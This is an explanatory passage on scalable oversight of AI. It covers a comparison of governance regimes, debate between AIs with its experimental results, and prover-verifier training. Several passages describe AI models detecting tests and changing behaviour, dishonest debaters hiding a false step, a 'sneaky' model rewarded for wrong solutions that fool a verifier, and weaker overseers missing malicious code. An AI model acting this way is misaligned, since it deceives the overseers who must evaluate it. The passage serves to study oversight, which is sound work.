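Rost argues that oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate the system for themselves, an assumption people rarely state. He compares six ways of governing AI, ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed its overseers'. At one end is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. It does no better than untrained volunteers, and it is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret, so a court could fix this by ordering the company to disclose how it works. At the other end are the most advanced AI models, which can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to their parameters and training records isn't enough.

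Rost assigned the ratings in this comparison himself and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The rules for the most capable systems are also the newest and include voluntary promises by AI companies, so weak institutions might explain the difference just as well as the gap in ability does.

### Debate between AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Each AI tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and that honest answers would therefore usually win.

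A judge might decide a question that is too big for her by having two AIs narrow down their disagreement. Suppose they disagree about the sum of a million numbers. The judge asks each for the sum of the first half and the sum of the second half. They must disagree about at least one half, so she picks that half and has them divide it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. She looks it up and sees which AI was wrong.

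Irving and his colleagues also tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, while the debaters saw the whole picture. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the two debaters took turns choosing them.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. In the same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. These judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI argue for one answer. Compared with judges answering on their own, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the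 judge couldn't see. Results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed.

Much of the best evidence comes from judges who lacked information rather than ability. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a quotation from it, but quoting a proof may not help a judge who can't follow the proof.

A dishonest debater may also give a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. If an argument has 100 steps and only one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is false. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in which one AI breaks its claim into steps and the other only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent,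 provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. In *Debate is Efficient with Your Time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues showed that in an idealised debate the judge needs to inspect very little, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, as in the example of the million numbers.

Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate in less ideal conditions by having people judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. People judged about 10% better after two AIs had debated a claim than after hearing from one AI adviser, though those with sceptical views improved less than those with mainstream views.

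Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one in several games. They rated the AIs on a scale like the one for chess players, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about one point in eleven games. With a gap of that size, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate, but only 10% of the time when it had to spot malicious code. These results come from games, but they suggest that debate may help a weaker overseer without making oversight reliable.

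### Training systems to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a system to produce answers that a weaker judge can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also trained the larger model to play a "sneaky" role, in which they rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

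Over the rounds, people with little time became better at checking the honest solutions and at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in checking its solutions. However, the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. The researchers also needed the right answers to train the verifier. They knew them because the problems were easy enough, but nobody has the right answers to the questions on which people most need help.

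The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is the best example so far of people checking work that they could not have done themselves. A diagnostic program can't prove that a patient has cancer, but it could mark the spot on the X-ray that it classifies as suspicious, so that the radiologist can order a biopsy there even if she sees nothing wrong.
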